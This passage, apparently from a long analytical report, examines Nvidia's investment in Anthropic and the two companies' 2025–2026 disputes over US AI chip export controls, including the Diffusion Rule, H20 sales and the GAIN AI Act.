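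Anthropic's later contracts with Google and Amazon allow a rough comparison with its Azure commitment. According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), the company must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Adding the $30 billion for Azure brings the total to $261.3 billion, of which Azure accounts for about 11 percent.

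Nvidia's true share is probably higher than that, because Amazon and Google rent out Nvidia GPUs alongside their own chips and Anthropic has other computing contracts. Still, these sums make it unlikely that Nvidia provides most of Anthropic's compute. The claim about GPUs is also out of date, because by November 2026 Anthropic was using AMD's chips too.

Anthropic could not replace Nvidia quickly, because each type of chip needs its own low-level software and data centres with spare capacity are scarce. But Anthropic already runs Claude on several types of chip, so it has done much of the engineering that a company using only Nvidia would still have to do. Losing Nvidia would have slowed Anthropic's growth and raised its costs, but Amazon and Google would have kept most of its service running.

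Nvidia depended even less on Anthropic. Its revenue for the year to January 2026 was $215.9 billion. The entire $30 billion would equal 14 percent of that, but Microsoft keeps part of the money and Anthropic spends it over more than one year.

### Huang's account of the missed investment

Nvidia could have had more of Anthropic's business if it had invested earlier. Huang told Patel that when Anthropic was young, he had not understood how much capital an AI developer would need from its suppliers. He had assumed such companies could raise money from venture capital firms, as other start-ups do. He now thought no venture firm would have put $5 billion or $10 billion into an AI laboratory at that stage.

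Google and Amazon did invest billions in Anthropic, and Huang said Anthropic used their computing power in return. He called this "my miss" and said he would not repeat the mistake.

Huang also argued that Nvidia could not have made the investment even if he had seen the need. Patel pressed him on this because Nvidia already had plenty of cash, and Huang conceded that the obstacle was partly habit. Nvidia had never made outside investments of that size, and "it wasn't in our sensibility to do so". Huang's repeated talk of regret does not fully fit his claim that Nvidia couldn't have invested, since a company that lacks the money has not made a mistake by failing to spend it. His regret suggests that judgement mattered at least as much as money.

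Nvidia's delay in investing was expensive because its 2025 agreement valued Anthropic at about $350 billion, after most of the company's early growth in value. Amazon's loans to Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 convert into shares at about $2.09 or $5.05 each, depending on the year of the loan, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November 2026, between 16 and 40 times as much.

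Huang said that Google and Amazon invested in Anthropic so that it would use their chips, and that Nvidia regretted not doing the same. His account supports critics of circular financing on one point, that the investment and the purchases were part of the same bargain. It also suggests that Nvidia was trying to win back business from two competitors, a more ordinary motive than inflating its sales. Huang said that Nvidia tries to support every leading AI developer instead of picking winners, and it has also invested in OpenAI.

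### What the stake allowed Nvidia to do

The investment gave Nvidia little formal power. The full $10 billion would buy just under 3 percent of Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion. The companies announced no board seat, no veto and no promise that Anthropic would stop using other chips.

Anthropic's structure would have limited the influence of even a much larger investor than Nvidia. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a late draft of Anthropic's prospectus, describes who controls the company after the listing. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic elects most of the board. The seven co-founders, including Amodei, jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Members of the public buy Class A shares, which have one vote each. Class N shares have the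 same financial rights but no vote except where the law requires one, and Anthropic describes their holders as "primarily strategic business partners".

Nvidia is one of those holders. It agreed to buy $10 billion of the non-voting shares when Anthropic listed, Technopolis News reported, which comes to about 120 million shares at $83 each. The shares it acquired under the 2025 deal are probably also Class N, since everything that Amazon and Google own is Class N, according to Lichtenberg. Even if those earlier shares carried votes, the founders could outvote Nvidia. If Nvidia sells its Class N shares to an unrelated buyer, they generally become Class A shares, which give the buyer voting rights.

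The founders' special share did not exist in January 2026. But a 3 percent shareholder cannot usually tell a company's chief executive what to do, and the announced terms did not restrict what Amodei could say about export policy.

Nvidia's control of scarce chips gave it more leverage than its stake in Anthropic did. It could, in principle, have filled the orders for Anthropic's capacity last. Huang told Patel that Nvidia fills orders roughly in the order they arrive and never sells to the highest bidder, though it may serve another customer first if a buyer's data centre is not ready. Outsiders cannot easily check his account. Punishing Anthropic would still have been awkward, because the promised capacity was in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Nvidia would have had to withhold chips from Microsoft, a far bigger customer, or persuade Microsoft to break its own contract.

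Nvidia could have withdrawn engineering help more quietly. Huang said that Nvidia's engineers often double the speed of an AI company's software on its chips. Losing that help would have made Claude more expensive to run on GPUs, but it would also have pushed Anthropic further towards TPUs and Trainium, which Nvidia was paying to avoid. And if Nvidia had not yet paid in full by 20 January, it could conceivably have used the closing conditions to try to back out. Anthropic could have survived that setback, since other investors soon offered far more than $10 billion.

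### The stake compared with the Chinese market

Huang has estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year to Nvidia. The maximum investment in Anthropic equaled about ten weeks of those sales. At Nvidia's gross margin of 71.1 percent for the year to January 2026, those sales would produce about $35.6 billion in gross profit. The 25 percent payment to the US government under the H200 policy would take up to $12.5 billion of that, leaving around $23 billion a year if Nvidia bore the whole cost.

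On those numbers, Nvidia had far more to gain from open exports than from pleasing Anthropic's chief executive, so it had no financial reason to soften its position on China for the sake of its investment. But Nvidia could only hope for the $50 billion, which depended on the US and Chinese governments. By the time of its annual report, Nvidia had sold only about $60 million of H20 chips under the export licences Washington granted in August 2025, and it told shareholders it did not know whether China would allow imports of the H200.

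The Anthropic shares turned out to be worth more than their January price implied. In November 2026, 송 reported an estimate that the original $10 billion investment would be worth $32 billion to $38 billion if Nvidia had invested the full amount. The paper gain would be $22 billion to $28 billion, about as much as Nvidia could have hoped to earn from a full year of unrestricted H200 sales in China after the payment to Washington.

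## The dispute over the AI Diffusion Rule in spring 2025

Nvidia already knew Amodei's views on selling AI chips to China when it agreed to invest in Anthropic in November 2025. He had argued for tighter export controls since January, and Nvidia had publicly mocked Anthropic over the issue in May. The May dispute was about the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips that the Biden administration issued a week before it left office.

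### Amodei's case in January 2025

On 6 January 2025 Amodei published *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Amodei and Pottinger (2025) warned that China was getting round US controls through shell companies, which set up data centres in countries that could still import the best chips. They wanted Washington to supply such countries only if the data centres met verifiable security standards and promised not to help China's AI efforts. They also wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States and its closest partners.

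The article already used the "country of geniuses" image and mentioned a Chinese chief executive who blamed the chip embargo. Anthropic later attributed the same complaint to Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder.

Amodei took this message to Davos two weeks after the article. He warned there of "1984 scenarios, or worse," which SiliconANGLE explained as a reference to George Orwell's novel about totalitarian government. Zurich Insurance's *Dario Amodei in conversation with Zanny Minton Beddoes* (2025) describes an interview in which he also discussed export controls with Minton Beddoes, who would moderate his panel a year later.

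That month DeepSeek released R1, and Nvidia's share price fell about 17 percent. Some commentators concluded that the controls were failing. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might even be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion in his 29 January essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, writing that DeepSeek's releases made the controls "even more existentially important". He estimated that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He argued that companies still spend as much as before, or more, to train better models because smarter models are so valuable.

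He illustrated this with invented numbers. In his example, $10 million buys a model that can do 40 percent of important coding tasks, and $100 million buys one that can do 60 percent. An idea that halves the cost cuts those figures to $5 million and $50 million. A company that still has $100 million to spend can then get a better model than either, so its larger supply of chips remains an advantage.

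DeepSeek's low costs did not surprise Amodei either. A year of normal progress should have cut the cost of training a model as good as the leading American ones to about a quarter. Amodei judged DeepSeek's V3, the model underneath R1, to be enough worse than those models to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth. Eight times DeepSeek's reported $6 million is $48 million, which is consistent with the few tens of millions that Amodei said Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train.

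This is a good reply to the claim that DeepSeek had made chips unimportant, but falling costs also help developers who are behind. If costs fall fourfold each year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power can match any given model about two years later, and sooner if it keeps buying chips. On Amodei's own figures, controls delay China but don't permanently deny it any particular capability, and the delay is most valuable if something decisive happens during it.

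Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to need millions of chips and to arrive, most likely, in 2026 or 2027. If China had those chips too, he foresaw a "bipolar world" in which China might put more of its talent and money into military uses than America did. If China did not have them, the United States and its allies would lead at least temporarily, and might make the lead last by using AI to build better AI. He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the benefits of AI in science and medicine. He did not repeat that distinction when he made the nuclear comparison in 2026.

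A reader replied in the forum post *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* that China could steal the first such models almost immediately, though it might lack the chips to run them at scale. Anthropic told the White House in March that the theft of one leading model could badly damage the whole system of export controls, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

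That spring, Amodei also conceded part of the case against export controls, saying in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that they may have the effect of "stimulating China". He thought Huawei was about four years behind Nvidia and would close the gap over ten or twenty years, but that the next ten years would decide which country dominated AI. He called himself "a big supporter of the diffusion rule".

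### What the Diffusion Rule would have done

Earlier controls had concentrated on China and a limited number of other destinations. The Diffusion Rule covered the whole world, so that Chinese companies could not simply buy or rent the same chips somewhere else. It sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Tier 1** consisted of close US allies, which faced few restrictions.
- **Tier 2** contained about 150 countries, according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership*. They could import advanced chips only within limits.
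- **Tier 3** consisted of about two dozen countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, together with Macau. The existing strict controls on them stayed in place.

Several friendly countries were in Tier 2. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) listed Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the close partners that faced restrictions. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, companies from Tier 1 countries could get permission to build beyond the Tier 2 caps but had to keep 75 percent of their AI computing power in Tier 1 countries. The rule also restricted exports of the trained weights of some AI models, but exempted open-weight models, which anyone may download.

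The government announced the rule on 13 January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters until 15 May, 120 days after formal publication, to comply with most of it.

Nvidia objected at once. Ned Finkle, its vice president of government affairs, called the rule "misguided" in a statement and accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes". He said officials had drafted the rule in secret, that it covered technology already found in gaming PCs, and that it would do nothing for US security. He also praised the first Trump administration, a week before Trump returned to office.

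### The changes Anthropic asked for

Anthropic submitted its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) to the Commerce Department on 29 April, about two weeks before the deadline. Anthropic strongly supported the rule and recommended three changes, two of which would have tightened the rule or its enforcement.

The exception was Anthropic's proposal to let Tier 2 countries with secure data centres obtain more chips or move up a tier. In return, they might have to sign anti-smuggling agreements with the US government. Countries at high risk of smuggling would have to sign one before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. They would have to align their export controls with America's, act against smuggling and remote use by China, and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military.

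Anthropic's second request was for a lower limit on small orders exempt from licensing. The rule let buyers in Tier 2 countries order fewer than 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, without a licence, and those orders did not count towards the national caps. Anthropic valued 1,700 H100s at about $40 million. *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025), a blog post the company published the next day, warned that smugglers could make repeated purchases just under the limit. Anthropic did not propose a new figure and left that to the committee of government agencies that reviews such questions.

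The concern is partly justified, because thirty shell companies that each bought just under 1,700 chips could assemble about 50,000, the number of Nvidia chips DeepSeek reportedly had. To reach a million, China would need nearly 600 such purchases, which would be much harder to hide. A lower threshold would have made it harder to equip one strong Chinese laboratory, but it would have mattered less to the contest over millions of chips that Amodei described in January.

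Third, Anthropic asked for more money and monitoring staff for BIS to enforce the controls. It also asked the administration to keep the rule and its deadline in place while considering any changes, because Chinese companies were stockpiling chips and a delay would give them more time to do so. Anthropic had made most of these requests to the White House in March, when it also asked for a ban on the H20.

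Some of the evidence in the submission was weaker than it looked. Anthropic cited the research group Epoch AI's finding that American developers were increasing the computing power behind their models fivefold a year, while Chinese developers had slowed to threefold. It presented this as a sign that export controls had worked. But the Chinese slowdown began in late 2021 and the first AI chip controls came in October 2022, so the controls cannot have started the slowdown, though they may have prolonged it. Epoch also described at least one of its estimates for individual models as speculative.

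Anthropic had also changed how it used DeepSeek as evidence. In January Amodei wrote that DeepSeek was not much shorter of resources than American AI companies and that the controls were not the main cause of its innovations. By April Anthropic was citing DeepSeek as proof that "controls work", because Liang called the embargo his main constraint. Both can be true if DeepSeek had enough chips for its early models and expected to run short for later ones, which is roughly what Amodei predicted. In that case, DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is weak evidence for or against the controls' effectiveness.

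### Nvidia's reply and what each company stood to gain

Anthropic's blog post said that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia responded on 1 May. A spokesperson told CNBC that American firms should "focus on innovation and rise to the challenge" and not "tell tall tales" about "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Newsio, *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling tall tales*, 2025).

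More seriously, Nvidia accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to Nolan (2025), *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’*. Nvidia also said that China had half of the world's AI researchers and skilled people at every level of the industry. Amodei largely agreed about the talent. He had called DeepSeek's staff "very talented engineers", and he considered their talent a reason to deny them chips.

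An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "national security is bigger than the interest of any single company". The spokesperson stood by the submission and said the problem of shell companies and smuggling was well documented.

That reply could apply to either company. Nvidia stood to lose sales in about 150 countries, on top of those it had already lost in China. Anthropic stood to gain because the controls would slow its Chinese competitors and the caps would leave more chips for American buyers. Anthropic said in its own submission that a chip shortage was limiting American AI companies. But OpenAI and Google would have benefited in the same way, so the rule offered Anthropic no obvious advantage over its closest rivals. Amodei also said that his support for controls predated DeepSeek's rise.

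Nvidia also had a substantial argument. Nolan quotes Jensen Huang, its chief executive, warning the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the rule would force the American chip industry to retreat from the rest of the world as it had from China. "Our absence will not stop demand," Huang said, adding that Huawei was already building AI data centres in other countries.

Amodei and Pottinger had answered this in January, writing that there was "not a single noteworthy cluster" of Huawei's Ascend chips outside China, which suggested that Huawei could barely supply its home market. Anthropic added in April that only about 20 percent of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips were made without defects, a figure that had not improved since 2020. With so few chips to export, Huawei could not have replaced Nvidia across 150 countries in 2025.

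Huang's warning is more convincing over the long term. A government that cannot be sure of buying American chips has a reason to support another supplier, even an inferior one. The rule would have created that doubt in countries that posed little threat, such as Poland and Switzerland. Anthropic's proposed agreements would have reduced the problem for countries willing to sign them.

### The evidence for smuggling

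Both of the cases Nvidia ridiculed were real, but neither involved advanced AI chips.

On 25 November 2022, Chinese customs officers stopped a woman crossing from Macau into the mainland city of Zhuhai who said she was five or six months pregnant. They found 202 processors and nine smartphones, according to the customs statement reported in Bloomberg's *Woman With Fake Baby Bump Caught Smuggling Computer Chips Into China*. Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* identifies the processors as Intel Alder Lake chips, which are ordinary PC processors. Anthropic's footnote cited an article with "Intel Alder Lake CPUs" in its title.

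The motive was probably to avoid tax. In *Smuggler Nabbed with 306 CPUs Stuffed in Girdle*, a report on a similar case, Tyson notes that mainland China charges 13 percent value-added tax on consumer goods, while Macau and Hong Kong charge none. Someone who carries PC processors from either city into the mainland can avoid the tax without breaking any American export rule.

Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported finding the lobsters on 28 April 2023, when its officers searched a private car at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau. The driver had declared the car empty, but officers found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot, worth about HK$600,000 in total. NEWS.am, citing The Verge, reported that the cards looked like outdated Nvidia Quadro models from the mid-2010s.

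The value alone makes it very unlikely that the cards were advanced AI chips. HK$600,000 was about $76,500, so even if the lobsters had been worth nothing, the cards would have averaged less than $1,100 each. Anthropic's figure of $40 million for 1,700 H100s works out to about $23,500 each.

PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* defended Anthropic by pointing out that it was citing actual cases. Anthropic's wording was also literally accurate, since it wrote "processors" and "GPUs". But it used the cases to show how smugglers evade controls on advanced chips, and readers understood them that way. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*, for example, summarised the claim as smugglers "hiding AI chips". Nvidia was right that the cases were poor evidence about its large AI systems, but it wrongly suggested that Anthropic had made them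 up.

The submission also gave two larger examples that Nvidia's published reply did not address. The first has a similar weakness, since the chips involved can hardly have been Nvidia's best. Anthropic wrote that a South Korean company had helped send 53,000 banned American chips to China between August 2020 and August 2023, and put their total value at $12 million. That is about $226 per chip, or roughly one percent of the price of an H100. The shipments also began more than two years before the first controls on AI chips.

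The Singapore example is much more relevant. Anthropic said prosecutors there alleged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. At $23,500 each, that sum would buy at most about 16,600 H100s, a third of DeepSeek's reported total. Reuters called it a fraud case in the headline Anthropic cited in its footnote, and in April 2025 it was still an allegation. Nvidia had said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with export controls, as Amodei noted in January.

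Smuggling on that scale could matter a great deal to one Chinese company, but legal sales were far larger. According to the submission, Nvidia shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, and Chinese companies ordered another 1.3 million before Washington restricted the chip in April 2025. Amodei had argued in January that smugglers might hide $1 billion of chips but would struggle to hide $10 billion. By that reasoning, the most important decisions were about what Nvidia could sell openly to China and to data centres abroad that Chinese companies could use.

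### The rule's withdrawal and Nvidia's change of approach

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply with its main provisions. BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and said it would publish a formal notice of withdrawal and, later, a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

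Nvidia got the result it wanted, but its attack on Anthropic probably contributed little. Officials, members of Congress and companies had argued over the rule since January, and Trump was reportedly considering changes before Nvidia and Anthropic fell out. Anthropic also got a policy it wanted that spring, the restriction on H20 chip sales, but the administration reversed it within months.

When Nvidia publicly questioned Anthropic's honesty and motives in this exchange, it was one of Anthropic's suppliers but not an investor, so it had no stake in the company to protect. Six months later it was offering Anthropic money and engineering help, although Anthropic had not changed its view on exports. Chhabra repeated that view to the Senate two weeks after the deal.

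## The H20 chip, the GAIN AI Act and the quarrel between the chief executives in 2025

In April 2025, a month before it dropped the Diffusion Rule, the Trump administration told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China. Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia warned investors to expect a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and orders it could no longer use. Anthropic had asked the White House for this restriction in March.

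### The H20 restriction and its reversal

At a press event in Taipei in May, Huang called the export controls a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to 50 percent in about four years. The controls would reduce Nvidia's share whether or not they held China back, so the figure is better evidence that they hurt Nvidia than that they failed.

In July Huang made his case to Trump at the White House and to senators, then left for Beijing, according to Axios' interview *Behind the Curtain — Jensen vs. Dario* (2025). Within days Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip and said he wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology. In August the administration required 15 percent of the revenue from these sales in return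 for the licences.

In its July response to the White House's AI Action Plan, Anthropic objected to H20 sales to China. It conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw processing power than the H20, but argued that no Chinese chip matched the H20's memory bandwidth.

IFP's comparison of the H200 with Huawei's Ascend 910C supports both halves of that statement, since it implies that the H20 has about a fifth of the 910C's processing power but 25 percent more bandwidth. It was therefore fair for Lutnick to call the H20 a weak chip for training and for Anthropic to call it a strong one for running models.

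Nvidia earned very little from the reversal. It sold roughly $60 million of H20s under the new licences, and Washington's 15 percent share of those sales would come to $9 million. Jones (2025), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on relationship-repair tour in DC*, noted that China was pressing its companies to support local chip suppliers.

### The dinner in 2022

Huang and Amodei had clashed in private well before they argued about China. In *The AGI Chronicles*, a book about the industry's rivalries, the journalist Kevin Roose describes an awkward dinner between them in 2022, when Anthropic was about a year old and had no public product. KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) covered the book on its release.

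Citing an excerpt, Freedman (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO called Jensen Huang 'kind of Trump-like' during heated dinner* that Huang called an Anthropic executive a "bean counter" after a comparison with Google's TPUs, and that Amodei called Huang "kind of Trump-like". It is unclear from the headline whether Amodei said this during the dinner or afterwards, when describing Huang's behaviour there.

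"Bean counter" is an insult for someone who thinks only about costs, so the comparison was probably about price. If so, the first known quarrel between the two men was an ordinary dispute between a supplier and a customer who had an alternative. But Roose's account became public four years after the private conversation, and its quotations are less reliable than the two men's on-the-record statements from 2025.

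### What Huang said in Paris

On 11 June 2025, at the VivaTech trade show in Paris, a reporter asked Huang about Amodei's prediction that AI could automate up to half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he "pretty much" disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. Nolan (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*, quoted the three beliefs he then attributed to Amodei:

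- AI is "so scary that only they should do it".
- AI is "so expensive, nobody else should do it".
- AI will put everyone out of work, which "explains why they should be the only company building it".

Huang added that companies that want AI to be safe should develop it openly, not "in a dark room". He expected some jobs to become obsolete and many new ones to appear, because companies that become more productive hire more people.

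The headline was close to his words, but readers could easily miss that the question had been about jobs. Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei*, a profile published that summer, says Huang made the "so scary" remark after Amodei called for export controls on GPUs. The order of events is correct, but Huang does not mention China or exports in Nolan's report.

Huang summarized Amodei's views inaccurately. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs, not that everyone would lose their job. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei "has never claimed that 'only Anthropic' can build safe and powerful AI", and pointed to his support for a national transparency standard that would bind Anthropic and its competitors.

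Huang's suspicion had some basis. Amodei wanted to deny Chinese developers the chips they needed to compete, and any safety rules are easier to follow for a company with a large legal and research staff. But neither point shows that he wanted a monopoly, because Google and OpenAI would have kept their chips under every export policy Anthropic proposed and could also afford the compliance staff.

Huang was more generous a month later. He told Axios that Amodei and the other executives issuing warnings were "really, really consequential and smart people", though he also said that "scaring people goes too far". He accepted that Amodei's forecast would be "absolutely correct" if people had no new ideas for work. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its policy work, replied that companies building the technology were obliged to be open about its likely effects on society.

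### Amodei's "outrageous lie"

Amodei himself answered in an interview with Alex Kantrowitz, who writes Big Technology and hosts its podcast. Kantrowitz opened the 30 July episode by promising that Amodei would "fire back at those who call him a doomer", according to the transcript in The Singju Post (2025).

Two published versions differ on what Amodei called a lie. In the Big Technology profile, he was responding to Huang's remark in Paris that "only they should do it". Amodei said, "That's the most outrageous lie I've ever heard," and called the claim a "bad faith distortion" because he had never said that Anthropic should be the only company to build AI.

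*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes the claim Amodei called a lie as the idea that he thinks only he can build AI safely and "therefore wants to control the entire industry". Huang's reported remarks in Paris do not contain that phrase, and Lichtenberg attributes the idea loosely to "figures like Jensen Huang". According to a notice on the article, Fortune used generative AI for a first draft, which an editor then checked.

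The longer wording is best read as a paraphrase. It is an understandable one, since a company would control the industry if it alone built advanced AI, but it turns Huang's sneer about Amodei's beliefs into an accusation about his ambitions. Headlines about an "outrageous lie" therefore make Huang's original charge sound more specific than it was.

Amodei's word "lie" was also too strong, because a lie requires the speaker to know that the statement is false. Huang may have believed that Amodei's warnings served Anthropic's business. Amodei still had good reason to be angry, because Anthropic had publicly corrected the claim in June.

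His anger also had a personal source. His father died in 2006 of an illness that doctors learned to cure in most patients within the next four years. Amodei told Kantrowitz that someone with that history does not need to be convinced that faster science is beneficial. In the same interview he dismissed as "nonsense" the arguments of some "doomers", who hold that nobody can build AI safely.

An Nvidia spokesperson replied that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic. Regulatory capture means bending rules to suit the companies they are supposed to restrain. Nvidia has a commercial interest in open-weight models, because every business that downloads one needs hardware to run it. Amodei called the open-source debate a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read a language model's workings from its weights the way a programmer reads ordinary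 code. This responds to a claim about transparency, but not to Nvidia's point that more people can test and improve a model they can download.

In its statement to Lichtenberg, Anthropic returned to the subject of chips and said it stood by its submission in favour of "strong and balanced export controls". By then Nvidia had won on both the Diffusion Rule and the H20, and Congress was becoming the better place for Anthropic to seek tighter limits.

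### How the GAIN AI Act would have worked

The GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence) would have put American customers ahead of Chinese ones by amending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to The American Bazaar. The provision was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by September 2025, and Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* says a bipartisan group of senators introduced it as a separate bill in early November.

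The GAIN AI Act would have required chipmakers to offer chips to American buyers before filling an order from China or another country under a US arms embargo. American buyers would have had 15 days to claim the chips, according to Particle.news' *Microsoft and Amazon Line Up Behind GAIN AI Act*. The chipmaker could then have exported only the chips they left unclaimed. Outlook Business' *Amazon Joins Microsoft to Push AI Bill* adds that exporters would have had to certify the state of US demand before shipping abroad.

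The bill also included a "trusted entities" clause, which would have let approved cloud providers with data centres overseas move chips abroad without applying for a licence each time. investingLive's *Amazon, Microsoft back bill curbing Nvidia's China chip exports* (2025) reported that the bill's corporate backers favoured this clause.

Supporters of the bill argued that selling chips to China left fewer for American companies. In its *Letter to Congress Keep the GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, published on 9 September 2025, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) rejected the idea that such sales "have no domestic opportunity cost". Nvidia replied that month that it never deprived American customers to serve foreign ones, and that the bill would solve a problem that did not exist.

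Nvidia was right about 2025, because it sold so few chips to China after April that hardly any American buyer can have been waiting behind a Chinese one. But such delays could easily have appeared once exports resumed. If Nvidia fills orders roughly as they arrive, as Huang says, it would fill an early order from China before a later one from Texas, whereas the GAIN AI Act would have put the Texas order first.

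*The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, objected that the bill would cover older chips that posed no threat to national security. Its example was the "HGX G20", evidently meaning the H20. The bill's right of first refusal would probably have had little effect on the H20, since few American companies wanted one when they could buy an H200. It would have mattered far more for the H200, which the US government was not yet letting Nvidia sell to China.

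Brookings argued that the United States would do better to expand clean energy for data centres and attract more AI engineers. Extra chips would sit idle if American companies lacked the electricity to run them, but those companies would presumably let the 15 days pass, and the right of first refusal would not then stop the exporter from selling to China. A stronger objection is that every Chinese order would have come with a waiting period and an uncertain quantity, which would have pushed buyers towards Huawei.

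### Anthropic's support during the investment talks

On 13 November 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon had joined Microsoft in backing the bill, which Anthropic also supported. Ammon News' *Amazon, Microsoft Back Effort to Curb Nvidia's Exports to China* relayed the story. Microsoft had supported the bill publicly, while officials in Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that they supported it. Meta and Google had not commented, according to The Decoder's *Tech giants push for priority chip access through new export restrictions*.

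Anthropic, Microsoft and Nvidia announced their deal five days later. A deal of that size takes longer than five days to negotiate, so Anthropic was almost certainly backing the bill while it negotiated with Nvidia. Its support may have begun well before the *Journal* reported it.

Microsoft also supported the bill, which makes Anthropic's conduct look less unusual. Nvidia signed the deal with both companies while lobbying against the bill. Either it did not ask them to drop their support or it did not think the bill worth losing the deal over, and it had little leverage to insist because Microsoft was one of its largest customers.

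The deal also gave Anthropic a larger commercial interest in the bill. Anthropic had promised to buy $30 billion of capacity from Azure, so it needed Microsoft to obtain chips on time, and priority for American buyers would have helped. Anthropic had sought tighter controls long before it made that promise, so the purchase cannot explain its position. Still, the GAIN AI Act would have served Anthropic's business more directly than the Diffusion Rule, because it would have helped American buyers get chips as well as reducing the supply to China.

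### The defence bill and the lobbying around it

The bill's prospects were uncertain from the start. CSIS pointed out that the House version of the defence bill had no matching provision, so supporters had to persuade negotiators from both chambers to keep it. The Decoder reported that some officials also doubted the law was necessary, because the Commerce Department could already enforce export controls.

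Nvidia had disclosed about $3.5 million in lobbying spending when the *Journal*'s story appeared, according to Particle.news. Federal disclosures list the issues a company lobbies on but do not divide the money among them, so nobody can tell how much of this Nvidia spent on the GAIN AI Act. Amazon and Microsoft, which were on the other side, each spend considerably more on federal lobbying in an ordinary year, though on a much wider range of subjects.

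Access to the president probably helped Nvidia more than its lobbying budget did. The New Republic's *Trump's New Best Bud Is Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* recounted that Huang closed a keynote that autumn by thanking his audience for "making America great again", and that days later Trump called him an "incredible guy" in front of foreign leaders. Anthropic's relations with the administration were much worse. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused the company of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Nvidia had made much the same charge in July.

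Both chief executives were in Washington in the first week of December. Huang discussed exports with Trump and Republican lawmakers, and told reporters that restrictions had not slowed China's progress. Jones reported that Amodei met administration officials and senators from both parties on 4 December to argue for strong controls. An Anthropic spokesperson called his conversations "productive and substantive".

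Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the final defence bill that month. Huang called the omission wise and said the act would have hurt the United States more than the Diffusion Rule. On 8 December, four days after Amodei's meetings, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200.

The January 2026 rule kept part of the bill's idea by making exporters certify that sales to China will not delay American orders. But it gives American customers no right to claim the chips, and the Commerce Department can change it without Congress's approval. Anthropic continued to seek limits in law, and in September 2026 it left a technology trade group that opposed three newer export bills, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

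## How commentators read criticism of an investor

Amodei had argued for chip controls for over a year before he spoke at Davos, and Nvidia had agreed to invest in Anthropic anyway. Much of the coverage still treated his remarks as a startling attack on a backer. The American Bazaar wrote that they "landed as a surprise" because of the companies' close ties. eWeek called it "a bit unusual" to rebuke an investor and wondered whether the investment would still go ahead.

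Some commentators explained Amodei's criticism by saying that Anthropic was now strong enough not to worry about Nvidia. Others thought the risk he was taking was a sign that he meant what he said. Sceptics thought he was protecting his company from Chinese competitors, and others thought his real target was the Trump administration, not Nvidia.

### One article behind several accounts

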